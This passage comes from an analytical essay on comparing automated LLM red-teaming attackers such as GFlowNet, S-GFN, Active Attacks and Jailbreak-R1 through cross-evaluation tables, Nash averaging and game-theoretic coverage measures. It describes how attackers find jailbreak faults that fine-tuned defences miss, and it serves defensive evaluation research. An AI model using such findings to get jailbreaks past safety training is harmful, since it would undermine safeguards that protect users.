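The high cell can come from a narrow attacker. PPO with a novelty bonus succeeds with 32.10% of its prompts against the GFlowNet defence on Qwen, slightly more than Active Attacks does. Yet the PPO prompts that Yun and colleagues print are nearly all requests for weaknesses in computer networks. The spread between runs implies that almost all of the 32.10% came from one run in three, in which PPO must have settled on a fault that the GFlowNet had missed. One such fault is enough to produce a high success rate if most of the attacker's prompts target it. PPO does not dominate the GFlowNet, because the GFlowNet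 succeeds with 20.05% of its prompts against the PPO defence. But the example shows that a success rate of about 30% against the GFlowNet defence does not prove that an attacker searched broadly.

### Starting success rates

Two attackers with different success rates on the untouched victim can produce a lopsided pair of cells even if each has found the same proportion of new faults, because the one with the higher rate has more successes to carry over to a repaired victim. This doesn't explain either headline pair, since the dominant attacker starts behind in both. Active Attacks starts behind the GFlowNet on every victim, by 13 percentage points on Qwen, and S-GFN starts about one point behind GFN.

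It matters a great deal for Jailbreak-R1, which succeeds with only 7.36% of its prompts on the untouched victim. Against the GFN defence it succeeds with 2.96%. GFN succeeds with 19.86% against the Jailbreak-R1 defence. The raw rates make GFN look nearly seven times as good at getting past its rival's defence. But 2.96 out of 7.36 is 40%, and 19.86 out of 93.75 is 21%, so the surviving shares put Jailbreak-R1 ahead. These are the surviving shares, in per cent, for the three attackers in the *Stable-GFlowNet* table with reliable starting rates:

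| Attacker | Success on untouched victim | GFN defence | Jailbreak-R1 defence | S-GFN defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFN | 93.75 | 5.0 | 21.2 | 0.03 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36 | 40.2 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| S-GFN | 92.55 | 24.3 | 60.8 | 0.8 |

GFN and Jailbreak-R1 each keep a substantial share against the other's defence. On this evidence neither contains the other, which the raw 2.96% hides.

S-GFN wins both of its head-to-head comparisons, whether measured by raw rates or surviving shares. It keeps 61% of its success against the Jailbreak-R1 defence, while Jailbreak-R1 keeps about 7% against the S-GFN defence. If S-GFN had found everything Jailbreak-R1 found, that 7% should be close to zero. The remainder might reflect faults that S-GFN missed, but it comes from very few prompts. Jailbreak-R1's 0.55% success rate is fewer than six prompts in 1,024, and about three get past even its own defence,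 so the excess is only about three prompts per trial. A few false alarms could produce the same figure, because the judge reads the prompt along with the reply and Jailbreak-R1 writes long, elaborate scenarios. The 0.55% is therefore weak evidence either for or against containment, though Kwon and colleagues use it to support the claim that S-GFN's attacks cover Jailbreak-R1's.

Jailbreak-R1 was at a disadvantage because it was a fixed checkpoint that had never trained on this victim. Kwon and colleagues say that it serves as a baseline "rather than a direct comparison to other attack methods". Their transfer experiment gives a rough idea of the size of this disadvantage. On Gemma3-4B, which none of the GFlowNet attackers had trained on, success rates dropped to 11.33% for GFN and 15.04% for S-GFN, compared with 3.03% for Jailbreak-R1. S-GFN's success rate was almost thirteen times Jailbreak-R1's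 on the victim S-GFN had trained on, and about five times on Gemma.

Dividing by the starting rate removes some of this handicap, but Jailbreak-R1 still didn't search this victim for faults. Its 40% share against the GFN defence may be due as much to a writing style very unlike GFN's as to any difference in the faults the prompts exploit.

The surviving share is also a ratio of two success rates, so it doesn't track individual prompts. Replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that failed on the untouched victim may work on a defence. The share can therefore exceed 100%. On the Gemma victim, the success rate of Active Attacks rises from 94.04% before repair to 95.21% after training on the in-context learning prompts, a surviving share of 101%. A better measure would take only the prompts that worked on the untouched victim, rerun them on the defence, and count how many still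 work.

### More or better training prompts

Yun and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each attacker, so the number of training prompts cannot explain why one defence was stronger than another. On Qwen, the GFlowNet's set even contained more prompts that worked, roughly 930 against 790 for Active Attacks. Kwon and colleagues report similar numbers of successes for GFN and S-GFN, 962 and 976.

The prompts also differed greatly in variety. GFN's 1,024 prompts used about 78 different words, and only 2% of their three-word sequences were distinct, so they carried about as much training signal as a few dozen prompts. S-GFN's prompts used about 1,500 different words, and 38% of their three-word sequences were distinct.

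The containment reading seems right for the high cell, where S-GFN gets past the GFN defence. If GFN keeps producing the same prompt, it has found little, so its defence ought to be weak, and the table is supposed to detect this. The low cell, where GFN fails against the S-GFN defence, could have another explanation. S-GFN's varied wording could teach the victim to refuse a whole kind of request, including requests that S-GFN never produced. GFN would then fail whether or not S-GFN had found the same faults.

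Yun and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker can find more faults yet produce less useful training data. They trained nine other models on prompts found against the small Qwen. The in-context learning attacker had found only about 15 working prompts in 1,024 against the small Qwen, while the GFlowNet had found over 900. Yet five of the nine models had a lower defence rate when trained on the GFlowNet's prompts than when trained on the in-context learning prompts. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 61.91% with the GFlowNet's prompts and 76.37% with the in-context learning prompts.

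The Active Attacks prompts produced rates between 97.49% and 99.35% on all nine models. These rates are impressive if the goal is a good training set, but it is harder to infer from them which faults the attacker found, because nobody had searched those nine models for faults.

A fairly small experiment could separate the two explanations. It would remove every prompt that resembles GFN's in subject or wording from S-GFN's training set, replace them with the same number of other S-GFN prompts, and train a new defence. If GFN's prompts work against the new defence, the original defence had stopped them because S-GFN had found the same faults. If they still fail, the protection spread from other prompts, and the low cell is weak evidence of containment. The same test on Active Attacks would remove the prompts it collected in its first 1,000 steps. Neither study includes a test like this.

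### Practice on repaired victims

Active Attacks has a further advantage in the table because four-fifths of its training is against repaired models, whereas the other attackers first face one in the test.

The repairs follow much the same procedure as those in the test, including having the victim write the refusals. After the first 1,000 steps, the victim has learned to refuse the prompts a GFlowNet finds in that time. The GFlowNet defence in the table has learned to refuse prompts from a GFlowNet after 5,000 steps. The two models differ, but an attacker rewarded for getting past the first is well prepared for the second. The GFlowNet gets no such preparation against the Active Attacks defence.

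Fine-tuning may fix most of a failure mode but miss some cases, such as odd phrasings of a request that the victim otherwise refuses. An attacker that never trained against a repaired model would rarely find those cases, which is consistent with the GFlowNet's 0.20% success rate against its own defence. An attacker rewarded for beating repaired models will search for them. Some of Active Attacks' 31.28% success rate could therefore come from old failure modes that fine-tuning had only partly fixed.

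Yun and colleagues have a good reply, which is that their method is to practise on repaired victims. A developer wants to find the faults that remain after the easy ones are gone, and an attacker that finds them deserves the credit. Most of the prompts (77.38% on Qwen) also work on the original victim, so they can't depend mainly on quirks that the repairs introduced. The variety of hazard categories also grew from round to round and levelled off at about the fifth, as one would expect if the attacker was moving on to new subjects rather than only rephrasing old ones.

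S-GFN is a rough control because it trains against a fixed, untouched victim. Its lead over GFN is nearly as lopsided, so asymmetric dominance does not require practice on repaired models. Such practice might still explain part of the size of the effect in *Active Attacks*, where the attacker retains 40% of its success on Qwen, compared with 24% for S-GFN on the same victim. Other differences between the experiments make it impossible to attribute the gap to practice. For example, the judges are different versions of Llama Guard, and the GFlowNet baseline succeeds with 0.20% of its prompts against its own defence in one study and 4.69% in the other. Neither study directly compares Active Attacks with S-GFN.

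Training on repaired victims is now common at a much larger scale. OpenAI's GPT-Red learns by attacking a population of defender models that train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and still completing its original task, which discourages defenders from refusing everything. Wallace and colleagues use a varied population so that the attacker does not overfit to a single defender. Active Attacks has the same risk, since each round has only one repaired victim.

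If GPT-Red had a row in a cross-evaluation table, it would have an even larger head start than Active Attacks. To test it outside its training, OpenAI used scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with goals and environments unlike those it had trained on, and it found more working attacks than the human participants. A cross-evaluation table could likewise use defences that differ from the ones an attacker practised on, for example with another repair method or with refusals written by another model. An attacker that had mainly learned to exploit one repair method would then lose much of its lead.

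### Matching the strength of attacks

Researchers working on image classifiers encountered the problem of unequal attackers years earlier. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a grid similar to a cross-evaluation table. They trained each copy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on images from 100 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, altered by one kind of attack at one maximum size. They then tested every copy against 32 attacks of five types.

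Three of the types limit the size of the change to the pixels, and each measures that size differently. $L_\infty$ limits the largest change to any single pixel value, $L_1$ limits the sum of all the changes, and $L_2$ limits the square root of the sum of their squares. A fourth type changes the compressed form of the image that JPEG uses. The last, elastic deformation, warps the image slightly.

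Each attack type has its own scale, so it isn't obvious how to compare an $L_2$ attack of size 300 with an elastic attack of size 2. If the elastic attacks in a grid happen to be weak, every classifier will look resistant to warping. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this problem with their own data by deliberately choosing an unbalanced set of sizes from the full grid, which made the $L_1$ and elastic attacks look stronger than they were.

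To address this, they tested each attack type over a range of sizes, choosing the smallest and largest by the same criteria for every type. At the smallest size, a classifier trained against the attack should do about as well as an ordinary classifier does on clean images. At the largest, the attack should cause substantial errors even in a classifier trained against it, or distort the image enough to confuse people. They accepted only conclusions that held across the whole range, so the conclusions did not depend on exactly how the sizes of different attack types matched up.

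Two conclusions passed. Training against $L_2$ attacks gave slightly lower accuracy against $L_\infty$ attacks than training against $L_\infty$, and higher accuracy against all the other types. Training against elastic attacks of size 4 or more generally improved resistance to elastic attacks of that size and reduced resistance to every other type. A grid with one size per attack could not have shown that this loss of resistance was general.

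Current red-teaming tables show each attacker at only one strength, the one it had reached when training stopped. Comparing Jailbreak-R1 at 7.36% with S-GFN at 92.55% is like comparing a very faint distortion with a severe one. Researchers could borrow the remedy by saving each attacker at several points in its training, say when 10%, 50% and 90% of its prompts succeed, and building a defence from each. If S-GFN still dominated GFN at every matched success rate, its lead could not be an accident of when training stopped. S-GFN reaches a high average reward roughly 100 steps earlier than GFN in a run of 400, so it has more time to find varied attacks once it has learned to succeed.

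The same group then built a benchmark for attacks that a defence had never met. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 classifiers against eight kinds of attack, including new ones that imitate snow, fog and textured noise. To compare attacks of unequal strength they scored a classifier $M$ against an attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$ as

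$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)},$$

where Acc is the classifier's accuracy under attack and ATA is the best accuracy they could get by training directly against that attack. A score of 100 means that the classifier does as well as one built for the purpose.

Like the image score, the surviving share divides by a measure of attack strength, but it does so to keep a weak attacker from making every defence look good. The image score instead corrects for attacks that no defence can resist, which would make every defence look bad, and relies on the choice of sizes to deal with weak attacks. A red-teaming table needs both corrections, since GFN gets 4.69% of its prompts past even its own defence.

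The benchmark gave $L_2$ training an average score of 50.7 on six unseen attacks, compared with 14.0 for ordinary training. Scores improved substantially against every attack except fog, including attacks as unlike $L_2$ as snow and warping. No $L_2$ attack produces snowflakes, so the improvement against snow can't mean that the $L_2$ attack had already found the snow attack's images. Instead, protection carried over from training on one kind of attack to another kind, which is the alternative to containment as an explanation for the low cells in red-teaming. The improvement was only partial, since classifiers trained directly against a given attack scored above 80. In red-teaming, GFN's success rate fell almost to zero against the S-GFN defence. The image results make carry-over a serious possibility there but don't show that it can go that far.

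Training harder against one attack could also make a classifier worse against others. Increasing the size of the $L_\infty$ attacks in training from 4 to 32 raised the score against $L_\infty$ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average on unseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Training against $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together took twice the computation of $L_2$ training and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9. By contrast, AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits and uses no attacks, improved an ordinary classifier from 13.2 to 23.2.

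Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues produced a larger version of the benchmark in 2023, with 19 attacks, 18 of them new. On the eight attacks in its main test, ResNet-50 was 1.6% accurate after ordinary training, 10.0% after $L_\infty$ training and 13.9% after $L_2$ training. A newer classifier, ConvNeXt-V2-large, reached 19.2% with no training against attacks, although its accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack was 0.0%. Resistance to unseen attacks thus depended on the model and its general training as well as on the attacks used to harden it.

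*Position* (2024), a paper on making classifiers resilient to new attacks, says that even when a defence is known to resist one attack, there is little understanding of which others it will resist. GFN's 0.03% against the S-GFN defence is good evidence that the defence works on GFN's prompts, but because of this gap it is much weaker evidence that S-GFN had found the same faults.

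## Cycles among attackers and what averages leave out

The comparisons of S-GFN with GFN and of Active Attacks with the GFlowNet each involve only two attackers. Attacker A beats attacker B if A's success rate against B's defence is higher than B's against A's. With three or more attackers, the results can be intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, so the attackers may have no consistent ranking.

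### A cycle built from failure modes

The failure-mode model easily produces a cycle. Suppose the victim has three failure modes and every prompt works on the original victim. Attacker A puts 70% of its prompts in mode 1 and 30% in mode 2. B puts 70% in mode 2 and 30% in mode 3, and C puts 70% in mode 3 and 30% in mode 1. Training the victim on an attacker's prompts closes the two modes that attacker uses.

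| Attacker | A's defence | B's defence | C's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 0% |

B's defence leaves mode 1 open, so 70% of A's prompts get past it. A's defence leaves mode 3 open, but only 30% of B's prompts target that mode, so A beats B. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A.

Each attacker has found two of the three modes, so all three tie on coverage even though every pairing has a clear winner. A paper that compared only A with B would report 70% against 30% and might well conclude that A had found more of the victim's faults. A developer would do better to combine two attackers than to look for the best one, because any two together reach all three modes, and a victim trained on both sets of prompts would stop all three attackers.

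The cycle doesn't prove a tie, either. If mode 3 were split into eight separate modes, and B and C spread their mode 3 prompts over all eight, no cell would change. The victim would then have ten modes, of which A would have found two and B and C nine each, but A would still beat B by 70% to 30%.

One-sided results cannot form a cycle if training closes exactly the modes an attacker used. Under that assumption, B scores zero against A's defence only if A used every mode that B did. If A's modes include all of B's, B's include all of C's and C's include all of A's, the three sets are identical and every cell is zero, so none of the results is one-sided. If a real table had a cycle of one-sided results, fine-tuning must have closed more or fewer modes than the attackers had used.

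### Measuring how cyclic a table is

There is a standard way to separate the part of a table that a ranking can explain from the part that goes round in circles. It starts by subtracting each cell's mirror image:

$$M_{ij} = a_{ij} - a_{ji}.$$

The margin $M_{ij}$ is positive if attacker $i$ beats attacker $j$, and $M_{ji}$ is the same number with the opposite sign, which makes the matrix antisymmetric. Each attacker's rating is its average margin over all $n$ attackers, with a zero for itself:

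$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_{ij}.$$

If the ratings explained everything, $i$ would beat $j$ by exactly $r_i - r_j$. The remainder is the cyclic part:

$$c_{ij} = M_{ij} - (r_i - r_j).$$

The cyclic part of the margin $M_{ij}$ is the average, over every choice of $k$, of $M_{ij} + M_{jk} + M_{ki}$, the sum around the loop from $i$ to $j$ to $k$ and back. Over the whole table, the squares of the rating part and the cyclic part add up to the squares of the margins, so the cyclic share can be given as a percentage of the total. In the three-attacker example, all the ratings are zero, so the table is 100% cyclic.

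This is a Hodge decomposition. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced it for ranking alternatives from voters' scores, where the ratings generalise the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. Missing comparisons add a third part, which a complete table doesn't have. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) used the method to evaluate AI agents, applying it to the log-odds of winning a game in which one side's win is the other's loss. The two mirrored cells of a cross-evaluation table don't add up to 100%, so the plain difference between them is more natural here.

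In the table from Kwon and colleagues, S-GFN beats GFN by 22.50 percentage points, Jailbreak-R1 by 55.70 and Rainbow Teaming by 83.01. The sum of these margins, 161.21, divided by four gives S-GFN a rating of 40.3. Each rating also equals the difference between how often the attacker gets past other defences and how often other attackers get past its own defence. The two columns below give these rates, summed over the three rivals and divided by four.

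| Attacker | Its success against rivals' defences | Rivals' success against its defence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-GFN | 40.5 | 0.2 | 40.3 |
| GFN | 21.0 | 6.5 | 14.6 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 2.1 | 19.1 | −17.1 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.3 | 38.0 | −37.8 |

S-GFN's rating comes almost entirely from its attacks, and Rainbow Teaming's comes from a weak defence. The cyclic part is about 4% of the squared total.

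Even that 4% does not come from a cycle. S-GFN beats the other three, GFN beats Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming, and Jailbreak-R1 beats Rainbow Teaming, so the four rank in a consistent order. The 4% arises because the margins don't add up across pairs as they would if ratings fully explained them. For example, the ratings imply that Jailbreak-R1 beats Rainbow Teaming by about 21 points, but the actual margin is 4.

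Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that this can mislead. Elo, the chess rating system, uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict each player's chance of winning. Suppose player 1 beats each of two others 55% of the time, and player 2 always beats player 3. Player 1 is favored against both, but Elo rates player 2 higher, because always beating player 3 counts for more than narrowly losing to player 1. Averaging the margins defined above also puts player 2 first, and a third of the squared total counts as cyclic even though the game has no cycles. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a second number, consistency, which scales all of that player's margins up or down.

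The grid that Yun and colleagues report for the Qwen victim contains a small example of this. The GFlowNet gets 11.91% of its prompts past the REINFORCE defence, while REINFORCE gets 0.10% past the GFlowNet defence. Yet REINFORCE is rated slightly higher, at 16.37 to the GFlowNet's 16.34, because it does better against the defences built from in-context learning and supervised fine-tuning, which stop very little. Without those two methods in the table, the GFlowNet is rated higher, at −7.9 to REINFORCE's −12.0, which agrees with their head-to-head results.

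### What a lack of cycles means for coverage

None of the four grids from Yun and colleagues contains a cycle. Within each grid, the attackers can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it, apart from a few ties on Mistral. The ranking differs between victims, as PPO beats the GFlowNet on Qwen but loses to it on the other three.

There were few chances for a cycle to appear, though. An attacker that wins all its pairings cannot be part of one, and Active Attacks wins all of its pairings on every victim. In-context learning and supervised fine-tuning lose to all the others. That leaves one trio per victim, made up of REINFORCE, PPO and the GFlowNet, and one more in the *Stable-GFlowNet* table. Three pairings can turn out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so coin flips would avoid a cycle in all five trios nearly a quarter of the time. (Noise can also create cycles where there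 are none.)

The results also depend on the measure. For the three attackers with reliable starting rates, the raw margins are 2% cyclic. Using margins between surviving shares instead raises this to 20% and moves Jailbreak-R1 ahead of GFN. The attackers still don't form an actual cycle, but a ranking fits the table much less well.

The lack of cycles supports one of the claims in these papers. If S-GFN beats every rival, its result does not depend on a convenient choice of opponent. But this does not establish coverage, because subtracting one mirrored cell from the other discards how high both are. If three attackers have found entirely different faults, every off-diagonal cell is 100%, every margin is zero, and the table has no cyclic part, although each attacker has missed everything the other two found. Three attackers that had all found the same faults would produce the same margins.

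Research on Go gives a further reason for caution. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) studied a tournament between several versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and some older programs. The AlphaGo versions formed no cycle among themselves, and each improved on the last. But two of the weaker versions formed a cycle with Zen, a commercial program of a different design.

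One of those versions used only a value network, which judges positions, and the other only a policy network, which proposes moves. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in practically all of them, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings, with the policy version beating the value version 59% of the time and the value version beating Zen 58% of the time. An extended Elo that also gives each player a pair of numbers for cyclic effects predicts all three winners correctly.

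This trio is about 71% cyclic, calculated the same way as for the attackers. The policy version has the highest rating of the three, but it loses to the value version by 70 to 30. The full AlphaGo still beat everything else in the tournament, so a tournament can have a clear winner and still have strong cycles among the lower-ranked players.

*Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) took this further by studying the game separately from the agents that happen to play it. The table of AlphaGo agents showed no strong cycles, but a table built from a wide range of strategies for Go on a 3 by 3 board was strongly cyclic. A set of agents from one training programme can therefore show no strong cycles even when the game itself is strongly cyclic.

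The attackers in the red-teaming tables resemble the AlphaGo versions in this respect, because S-GFN and Active Attacks both build on the GFlowNet they are compared with. Jailbreak-R1 is the closest counterpart to Zen in either study, and it is also the attacker whose rank depends on the measure. An attacker of a very different kind would be a better test.

### Averages and worst cases

Most readers of these papers will see an average before the full grid. Yun and colleagues score each defence by its average defence rate against the six attackers. On Qwen, the victim model with no extra training scores 45.59%, so it appears to resist nearly half of the attackers' attempts.

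Two of the six attackers barely work. In-context learning succeeds with 1.43% of its prompts on the untouched victim and supervised fine-tuning with 0.62%, so both add a defence rate of about 99% to every average. Without them, the untouched victim's average falls to 18.9%. Here are the defence rates on Qwen with and without the two weak attackers, and against whichever attacker does best:

| Defence | Average, all six attackers | Average, without the two weak ones | Worst case |
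|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched victim) | 45.59 | 18.90 | 9.34 |
| In-context learning | 49.20 | 24.25 | 13.25 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.10 | 43.53 | 34.15 |
| REINFORCE | 87.66 | 82.00 | 66.44 |
| PPO with novelty | 88.53 | 83.21 | 76.11 |
| GFlowNet | 89.27 | 84.08 | 67.90 |
| Active Attacks | 99.31 | 99.06 | 97.10 |

Including the weak attackers in the average shrinks the differences between defences here but does not change their order. The GFlowNet defence is slightly ahead of the PPO defence on average but has a worse worst case, because of the PPO attacker. On the other three victims, the GFlowNet defence is ahead on both measures.

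The better summary depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. An average assumes that the attackers in the table appear equally often, which there is no reason to expect. The worst case describes an adversary who knows which attack works best. A defence can't improve its worst case by stopping attacks that were harmless anyway, but the worst case depends on a single cell, and on Qwen that cell is often PPO's, whose results varied enormously from run to run.

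Adding a near-copy of an attacker also changes the averages. If someone added a second PPO attacker that had a slightly different novelty bonus but behaved exactly like the first, the PPO defence's average would rise from 88.53% to 90.16%, and the GFlowNet defence's would fall from 89.27% to 86.21%. This would move the PPO defence into second place without changing what either defence can stop or any of the worst cases.

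Elo has the same weakness. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) describe three agents where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63.1% of the time.

Red-teaming papers usually compare a new method with its own variants and the methods most similar to it, so near-copies are common. Including them can easily skew a table unintentionally.

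### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that copies would make no difference. They defined a meta-game on the table in which two players each choose a team, which is a set of weights over the agents that add up to one. A player's payoff is the average margin of their team over the other player's, or $p^{\top} M q$ when the player chooses $p$ and the opponent chooses $q$.

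The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching. In this game, it is a team that no other team beats on average. If one agent beats all the others, the team is that agent alone. In rock-paper-scissors, it is a third of each. There may be several such teams, so Balduzzi and colleagues use the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread weights, which they prove is unique. Each agent's score is its average margin against that team.

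Their example of a copied agent starts with three agents, A, B and C, in a cycle with log-odds of 4.6, so each beats the next about 99% of the time and all three have an ordinary average of zero. Adding an identical copy of C changes the ordinary averages to −1.15 for A, +1.15 for B and zero for both Cs. B then seems to be the best agent because it now has two Cs to beat. Under Nash averaging, A and B each keep a third of the weight, the two Cs split the remaining third, and every agent still scores zero.

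For the *Stable-GFlowNet* margins, the method puts all the weight on S-GFN. The scores are 0 for S-GFN, −22.5 for GFN, −55.7 for Jailbreak-R1 and −83.0 for Rainbow Teaming. The order is the same as before, but the other three attackers' results against one another no longer count. For the Go trio, if one uses differences in win rate, the unbeatable team is 62.5% value version, 25% Zen and 12.5% policy version, so the agent with the highest rating gets the smallest weight.

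The scores can jump when the data change slightly. Balduzzi and colleagues add a small amount $\varepsilon$ of a straightforward ranking to a pure cycle of three agents. Up to $\varepsilon = 1/2$, all three agents tie at zero. Just above that value, the first agent beats both others and receives all the weight, and the second agent's score drops from 0 to about −1.5. Measured success rates are never exact, so a small error in one cell could determine whether a table has one winner or a three-way tie.

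### Objections and later methods

Nash averaging also has a version for agents and tasks, in which one player mixes agents and the other mixes the tasks on which those agents do worst. This version suits a cross-evaluation table well, with defences as agents and attackers as tasks. On the Qwen grid, the equilibrium puts 89% of the attackers' weight on PPO with novelty, 11% on Active Attacks and none on the other four. On the defenders' side, it puts 92% on the Active Attacks defence and 8% on the PPO defence, and the two tie for first place at 97.3%. The PPO defence ties for first even though it lets through more than a fifth of the prompts from three of the six attackers, because it stops PPO completely and PPO carries 89% of the weight.

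Lanctot and colleagues found the same effect on larger benchmarks and called it adversarial task selection. For eight agents on 54 Atari games, Nash averaging used four of the games and produced a four-way tie for first place. When they added a human player and an agent that moves at random, Nash averaging switched to four mostly different games. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, it put 86.5% of the weight on the only task where GPT-4 did not rank first, and GPT-4 then tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

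They also object to ignoring copied tasks, because an evaluator then has no way to give an important task more weight. How serious this is for red-teaming depends on what coverage is meant to measure. Ignoring copies is right for counting failure modes, since five attackers that find the same fault have found only one. But if faults are weighted by how often people will run into them, it may matter that five separate teams found the same fault.

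Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which they call "garbage in, garbage out". Their method uses the agents it is given to determine which tasks matter, and the tasks to determine which agents matter, so it cannot detect a difference that none of those agents brings out. Although it can prevent ten similar attackers from counting ten times, it cannot compensate for an attacker that nobody has built.

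Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat evaluation as an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the agents. They favour maximal lotteries, a voting rule that solves the same kind of game as Nash averaging but uses the number of voters who prefer one agent to another. Duplicating an agent doesn't affect the result, but the evaluator can still change it by duplicating a task, which gives that task more votes. On the Qwen grid, the Active Attacks defence would win outright, since it does better than the PPO defence against five of the six attackers. The GFlowNet defence would beat the PPO defence by four votes to two, but two of its four votes come from the attackers that barely work, against which the defences differ by half a percentage point. Without those two votes, the result would be a draw.

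*Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a more general rediscovery of maximal lotteries. It also offers a rating that doesn't change when copies are added, even in games with more than two players and payoffs that don't sum to zero. An earlier extension of Nash averaging to such games could not guarantee this.

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the meta-game that makes the equilibrium unique and limits how far it can move when the payoffs change. It also computes a separate set of winners for each context, such as a type of prompt or a group of users. For red-teaming, the contexts could be hazard categories, so one attacker might win on privacy and another on violent crime.

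The drawback of this stability is that copying an agent can raise its total weight. A common penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is smaller when the weight is spread over more agents, including copies. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 and a penalty of half that sum, adding a copy of scissors raises the total weight on scissors from 33% to 36%. Balduzzi and colleagues had noted the same drawback in an older way of smoothing the equilibrium.

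Researchers can test how much copies affect a ranking. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) starts with eight agents, adds eight clones that rank directly above or below their originals on every task, and checks how well each method ranks the original eight. A red team could similarly retrain one of its attackers with a new random seed, add the result as an extra row and column, and check whether the order of the original attackers changes.

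## Population-based evaluation in game-playing AI

Cloning an attacker and Nash averaging both start from the agents already in the table. Researchers who train game-playing agents also need to know what those agents lack, because they have to choose opponents for the next agent to learn from.

The usual way to train a Go or chess program is self-play, in which the program keeps learning to beat its own latest version. This works if a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) examines games where this condition fails. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, so it beats each previous version but returns to where it started. In a purely cyclic game, all agents have the same average score, so there is no best one. The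 paper therefore scores the population, meaning all the agents trained so far taken together. It describes one of its measures as quantifying "coverage", which makes it the closest thing in game research to the claim that red-teaming papers draw from cross-evaluation tables.

### The gamescape

Their starting point is a matrix of margins like the one used earlier to look for cycles. For rock, paper and scissors, in that order, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it is

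$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1\\ 1 & 0 & -1\\ -1 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is one agent's record against the others. A player who picks rock half the time and paper half the time has the average of the first two rows, (0.5, −0.5, 0). The empirical gamescape is the set of all such mixtures:

$$\mathcal{G} = \Big\{ \sum_i p_i A_i \;:\; p_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i p_i = 1 \Big\},$$

where $A_i$ is row $i$. Here it is a triangle with the three pure strategies at its corners. Adding a second copy of scissors makes the matrix bigger but leaves the triangle as it was, so copies do no harm.

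The rank of the matrix, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others, is an upper limit on the number of dimensions the shape needs. For rock, paper and scissors, the rank is 2. Balduzzi and colleagues treat the rank as an indicator of how complex a game and its players are. They built populations of 40 agents for several simple games, and the shapes needed only one or two of a possible 40 dimensions.

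Rank is too crude a measure to count a set of attackers' independent discoveries from a small table. Three agents with ratings of 2, 1 and 0 have the rows (0, 1, 2), (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, −1, 0), which lie on a single line, as expected of a plain ranking. Their table still has rank 2, the same as for rock, paper and scissors, and so does the table of any three agents unless they all tie. The margins among the four attackers that Kwon and colleagues tested in both roles have rank 4, the highest possible, although those attackers form no cycle and two dimensions account for 98% of the squared total. Measured rates almost never fit the exact pattern that a lower rank requires, so nearly any table of four attackers will have rank 4.

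Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, make a similar objection. A player who chooses rock 99% of the time and one who chooses it 98% of the time are different, but nobody would call the pair diverse, and rank can count them as two. Their alternative imagines a random draw of agents that tends to avoid picking similar ones, and measures the average size of the draw:

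$$\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(I - (AA^{\top} + I)^{-1}\big).$$

Rock, paper and scissors together score 1.5, and adding a near-copy of rock would raise the score very little. But the score depends on the units. For the four red-teaming attackers, it is about 1.2 when the margins are written as fractions and 4.0 when the same margins are in percentage points. Scaling every row to the same length, which the paper also discusses, removes that problem but gives a weak attacker's few successes as much influence as a strong attacker's many.

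### Comparing populations

To compare two populations, Balduzzi and colleagues let each side choose the mixture of its own agents that does best against the other side's best mixture. The relative population performance is the average margin that results,

$$v(P, Q) = p^{\top} A_{P,Q}\, q,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two mixtures and $A_{P,Q}$ holds the results of $P$'s agents against $Q$'s. Suppose one side has only rock and paper and the other has all three. The short-handed side does best to play rock a third of the time, its opponent answers with paper two thirds of the time and scissors otherwise, and the score is −1/3. With scissors added it rises to zero. A population that can do everything another can do, and more, never scores worse against anybody.

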